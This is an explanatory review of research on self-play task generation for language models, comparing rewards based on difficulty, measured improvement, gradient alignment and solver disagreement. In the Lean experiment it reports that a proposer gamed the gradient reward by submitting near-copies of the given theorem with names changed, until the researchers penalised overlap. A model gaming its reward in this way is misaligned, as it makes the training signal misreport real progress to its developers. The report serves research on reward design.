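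The labels may have mattered little because the proposer struggled to write problems that matched them. The solver's average success rate was 0.55 on problems meant to be easy, 0.45 on medium ones and 0.36 on hard ones. For the easy problems, the standard deviation was 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.50 for that average, so the solver must have solved most of them either nearly every time or almost never. Wilf and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of very loose control over difficulty.

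*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* introduces PROPEL, a method for controlling difficulty more tightly. It trains a probe to predict a task's difficulty from a model's activations, then rewards the proposer based on that prediction. This roughly doubled the share of tasks at a suitable difficulty in mathematics, code and software engineering, without running the solver during the proposer's training. But the solver won't necessarily learn anything useful from tasks just because it solves them at a suitable rate.

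### Rewarding measured improvement

Sundaram and colleagues measure learning value directly. Their system, SOAR, starts with competition problems that a model with 3 billion parameters failed in all 128 attempts. The proposer never sees these problems. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes several sets of 64 questions with answers.
2. For each set, a copy of the solver trains on the questions for ten steps.
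3. The copy attempts 64 of the real problems.
4. Every question in the set earns the same reward, which is the copy's accuracy minus the original solver's.

If the original solver gets one of the 64 problems right and the copy gets three, the reward is 2/64, or about 0.03. One lucky answer changes the reward by about 0.016, so SOAR trains several copies on each set and averages their results. It then discards the copies, but when the average reward over the last three rounds passes 0.01, it keeps the solver trained on the best set as the new starting point.

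When Sundaram and colleagues trained a model only on the hard problems from MATH, it solved 9.6% of similar test problems at least once in 32 attempts. Adding questions invented by SOAR raised this to 18.9%. Making four times as many attempts at each hard problem in training, without SOAR's questions, added only 2.8 points to the 9.6%. On HARP, another collection of competition problems, SOAR's questions added 4.2 points.

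The original model could already solve some of the test problems. Sundaram and colleagues report in their summary of the work that it solves about 8% of them within 32 new attempts, despite the earlier 128 failures. SOAR therefore made rare successes more common, but the experiment doesn't establish that SOAR can help a model solve problems it had no chance of solving.

The researchers also trained three proposers in the same way but rewarded them for moderately difficult questions. Questions from one of the three led to little or no progress on the real problems. These proposers also became repetitive. A measure of the number of distinct ideas in a set of 128 questions fell from 34.9 before training to 10.8, but stayed between 32 and 35 for proposers trained on measured improvement. This is good evidence that a difficulty reward can teach a proposer to write worse questions, although it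 comes from one small model.

Surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 63% of SOAR's most useful questions to be well-posed but only 32.8% of their answers to be fully correct. The proposers trained for moderate difficulty had more correct answers (55%) but worse results.

SOAR's conditions were much safer than those in the runs where bad tasks caused collapse, which could explain why the results seem to conflict. SOAR's solver trained on at most 256 invented questions, and the final training also included real problems with correct answers. The proposer loses reward if its questions make the solver worse on the real problems. In R-Zero and in the unchecked runs by Pu and colleagues, nothing outside the loop corrected the errors.

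### Predicting improvement from gradients

SOAR takes a lot of compute because it trains copies of the solver to score each set. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates a task's learning value without that extra training, by checking whether a small training step on the task would also help with a chosen set of reference problems.

The estimate uses gradients. Let L(θ) be the solver's loss on the reference problems, where θ stands for all its parameters. A lower loss means that the solver gives the correct solutions a higher probability. The gradient of L, written g_ref, lists how quickly this loss rises as each parameter increases. Let g be the same kind of list for the loss on an invented task. A training step of size η on that task changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, so the improvement on the reference problems is

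U = L(θ) − L(θ − ηg)

If the step is small, the loss changes by nearly the same amount as it would along a straight line. Each parameter moves by −η times its entry in g, and multiplying that movement by the matching entry in g_ref gives its effect on the reference loss. Adding up the effects gives

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η(g · g_ref)

and therefore

U ≈ η(g · g_ref)

Here g · g_ref means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to η².

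Suppose a model has only two parameters and g_ref is (3, 4). Task A's gradient is (4, 3), so g · g_ref is 12 + 12 = 24. Task B's gradient is (24, −10), so g · g_ref is 72 − 40 = 32. Task B scores higher because its gradient is much larger, although it points in a rather different direction from g_ref.

*CompassPlay* therefore divides the result by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0.96 for A and 0.25 for B. The derivation itself supports the undivided version, which estimates the actual improvement, but a proposer could raise that score by writing tasks whose gradients are larger but no better aligned with those of the reference problems. In one pair of runs, the undivided version did better on mathematics until about step 160, and the cosine did better after that. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine was ahead by 2.3 points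 on coding and 3.0 on mathematics.

### CompassPlay against a difficulty reward

The main experiment used Absolute Zero's coding tasks and a model with 7 billion parameters. The reference set was 32 MATH problems with correct solutions, which the proposer never saw. The scores below are averages over the last quarter of training:

| Training | Three coding benchmarks | Five mathematics benchmarks |
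|---|---|---|
| None | 46.63 | 40.54 |
| Solver only | 55.01 | 48.03 |
| Proposer rewarded for difficulty | 56.91 | 47.72 |
| Proposer rewarded by *CompassPlay* | 58.41 | 50.37 |

*CompassPlay* beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The mathematics result is less certain, because *CompassPlay*'s three runs had a standard deviation of 2.87 points, which is larger than the gain.

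Training with the difficulty reward did no better on mathematics than training the solver alone, where the same model still wrote the tasks but was not rewarded for making them hard. On coding, the difficulty reward scored 1.9 points higher than the solver-only run. The mathematics result is perhaps the most direct evidence that a difficulty reward may add little, but it rests on a single solver-only run.

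Computing the gradients makes each training step about 37% longer. When each method had 60 GPU-hours, *CompassPlay* and the difficulty reward scored almost the same on both coding and mathematics. With 69 GPU-hours, *CompassPlay* led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. Its larger lead in the table therefore comes partly from using more computation. *CompassPlay* still used far less computation per step than the researchers' own version of SOAR, taking 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps while SOAR took 109 for 20.

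A second experiment applied the method to the Lean theorems from Self-Guided Self-Play. This time the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that theorem's proof. The easiest way to match the gradient was to repeat the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, compared with fewer than 1% under the difficulty reward. In an earlier sample, 77.5% were the original theorem with only the names changed.

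The researchers fixed this by multiplying the cosine by 1 minus the overlap in wording between the two theorems. The share of near-copies stayed below 0.5% in later rounds. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. *CompassPlay* had reached 2,010 by round 93, with 40% fewer GPU-hours. Both methods were finding new proofs slowly by then, so a small lead in theorems corresponds to a large difference in GPU-hours. Each figure comes from one run.

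*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for software repair, but sets it to zero unless the task passes a series of validity checks. For example, the tests must distinguish broken code from repaired code, and at least one valid repair must exist. After three rounds, the model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, 7.8 points more than before training and 3.4 points more than SSR, an earlier self-play method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the system also used a larger model to extract lessons from the solver's past attempts.

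### What measured learning requires

These methods measure whether a task helps with those problems rather than how hard it is, so someone has to choose the problems. SOAR needs real problems with known answers, and *CompassPlay* used 32 solved problems in its coding experiment. Xiao and colleagues use a separate set of trusted software tasks. In the Lean experiment, the solver's own proofs served as references, but people had chosen the theorems.

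Choosing a target set is reasonable for a developer who wants a model to improve at competition mathematics. A developer who wants to improve general ability would need a target set that represents everything they care about, because training a proposer on 32 algebra problems would not push it to write tasks that improve translation.

The methods also work less well when the target is much too hard for the model. Early in 2026, months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Sundaram and colleagues imagined a future model finding the stepping stones to a proof. But if that had been SOAR's only target, nearly every set of questions would have scored zero, because ten training steps would hardly ever have led to a proof. *CompassPlay* needs a correct solution to compute the reference gradient, so it can't be used directly on an unsolved problem. In both cases, the developer would need easier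 problems that lead towards the target, and choosing those problems also requires some idea of difficulty.

*CompassPlay* also uses success rates, as a measure of difficulty, to decide which tasks are eligible for its gradient reward. The solver must solve a task in some attempts but not all, and the Lean experiment excludes the easiest tasks in each round as well. *CompassPlay* then uses the gradient to rank the remaining tasks.

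### Disagreement between different models

Another proposal keeps difficulty as the target but measures it with several solvers. A single solver's agreement rate can't distinguish an easy question from one on which the solver always makes the same mistake. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) therefore adds two more solvers to R-Zero: a copy of the original solver with more random sampling, and a Llama model. Each solver answers a question ten times and submits its most common answer.

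The disagreement score is the entropy of the three answers divided by its largest possible value, log 3. It is 0 if all three agree and 1 if all three differ. If two agree and one differs, it is

−(⅔ log ⅔ + ⅓ log ⅓) / log 3 ≈ 0.58

Suppose the original solver and its copy answer 12 every time, while Llama answers 15 every time. R-Zero would give this question no reward, because its one solver always gives the same answer. The new reward adds half the disagreement score to a measure of how evenly all 30 answers are split, which gives 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62.

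The solver's average on three sets of competition problems rose by 1.34 points over R-Zero's first iteration, while its score on primary-school problems fell by 0.60. But the new system had one more round of training than that iteration, so the disagreement score may not account for the whole gain. The new system also took about three times as many GPU-hours. Selvendran and Zhang ran only one round with the new reward, so they couldn't test whether it prevents the decline that R-Zero shows over several rounds.

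Disagreement doesn't guarantee that a question is valid either. The ambiguous question about drawing two balls from a bag would earn a high score if the models interpreted it differently. Two of the three solvers also have the same parameters, so the solvers may often disagree only because Llama got the answer wrong.

### Is there anything left to learn?

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play stalls when new tasks stop containing anything new for the model to learn, even if they keep getting harder. Their measure looks for the most economical description of a set of tasks, which has two parts: a model of the patterns, and whatever the model still can't predict. In symbols, it chooses the model P that minimises

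|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where X is the data and |P| is the length of the model's description. Only models within a fixed limit on size and computing time qualify. The learnable information is |P| for the best of these models, and the second term is what still looks like noise.

A thousand copies of one sum contain almost no learnable information. Neither do a thousand random coin flips, because no rule predicts them. A thousand different sums contain some if the model can't yet add. Multiplying longer and longer numbers may remain difficult for a model that already knows the method, but it offers few new patterns.

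To estimate this quantity, Liu and colleagues train a model on the tasks and add up how much better it predicts each token after training than when it first saw that token. Among Absolute Zero's three types of task, writing a program from examples contained much more learnable information than predicting a program's input or output. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information rose and fell sharply instead of growing steadily.

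This fits the idea that a proposer can make tasks harder without making them more instructive, but the experiments were small and don't show that more learnable information leads to better results. A made-up spelling system would contain a lot of learnable information but wouldn't help with mathematics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that not all learnable information helps with the tasks people care about, and that researchers haven't yet widely validated the measure. It also requires a training run for each set of tasks, so it doesn't obviously use less compute than SOAR.

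### Rapid progress without a general measure

Leading models have improved quickly in mathematics without any publicly known difficulty measure that works across mathematics and language. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, and Faisal reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This progress suggests that the lack of a general measure has not been a severe obstacle.

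The argument strongly suggests that self-improvement can go far without such a measure of difficulty. It is less convincing against the claim that a better measure would help, because nobody knows how fast the same models would have improved with one. Laboratories can also buy tasks from experts, use more computation or improve their training methods. However, *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* describes the supply of training tasks as the limit on progress in reinforcement learning.

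AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics, where many answers can be checked but no setting controls difficulty. This suggests that a reliable check matters more than an exact scale of difficulty. But a check also lets a developer count how often a model succeeds, which gives a rough measure of difficulty for that model. Tasks that call for judgement usually lack both the check and the measure.

Laboratories have published some of their methods for choosing tasks. Sundaram and colleagues list Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among systems that apply a curriculum to a curated set of problems. They list DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, among those that filter problems by difficulty. They also describe how AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, generates variations of a theorem it is trying to prove and trains on them. Researchers at Meta and Alibaba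 worked on SOAR and *Socratic-SWE*, but those experiments used models with only 3 billion and 9 billion parameters. None of these accounts explains how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google chose the training tasks for their leading 2026 models, so they don't show whether those companies found a better measure of difficulty or managed without one.
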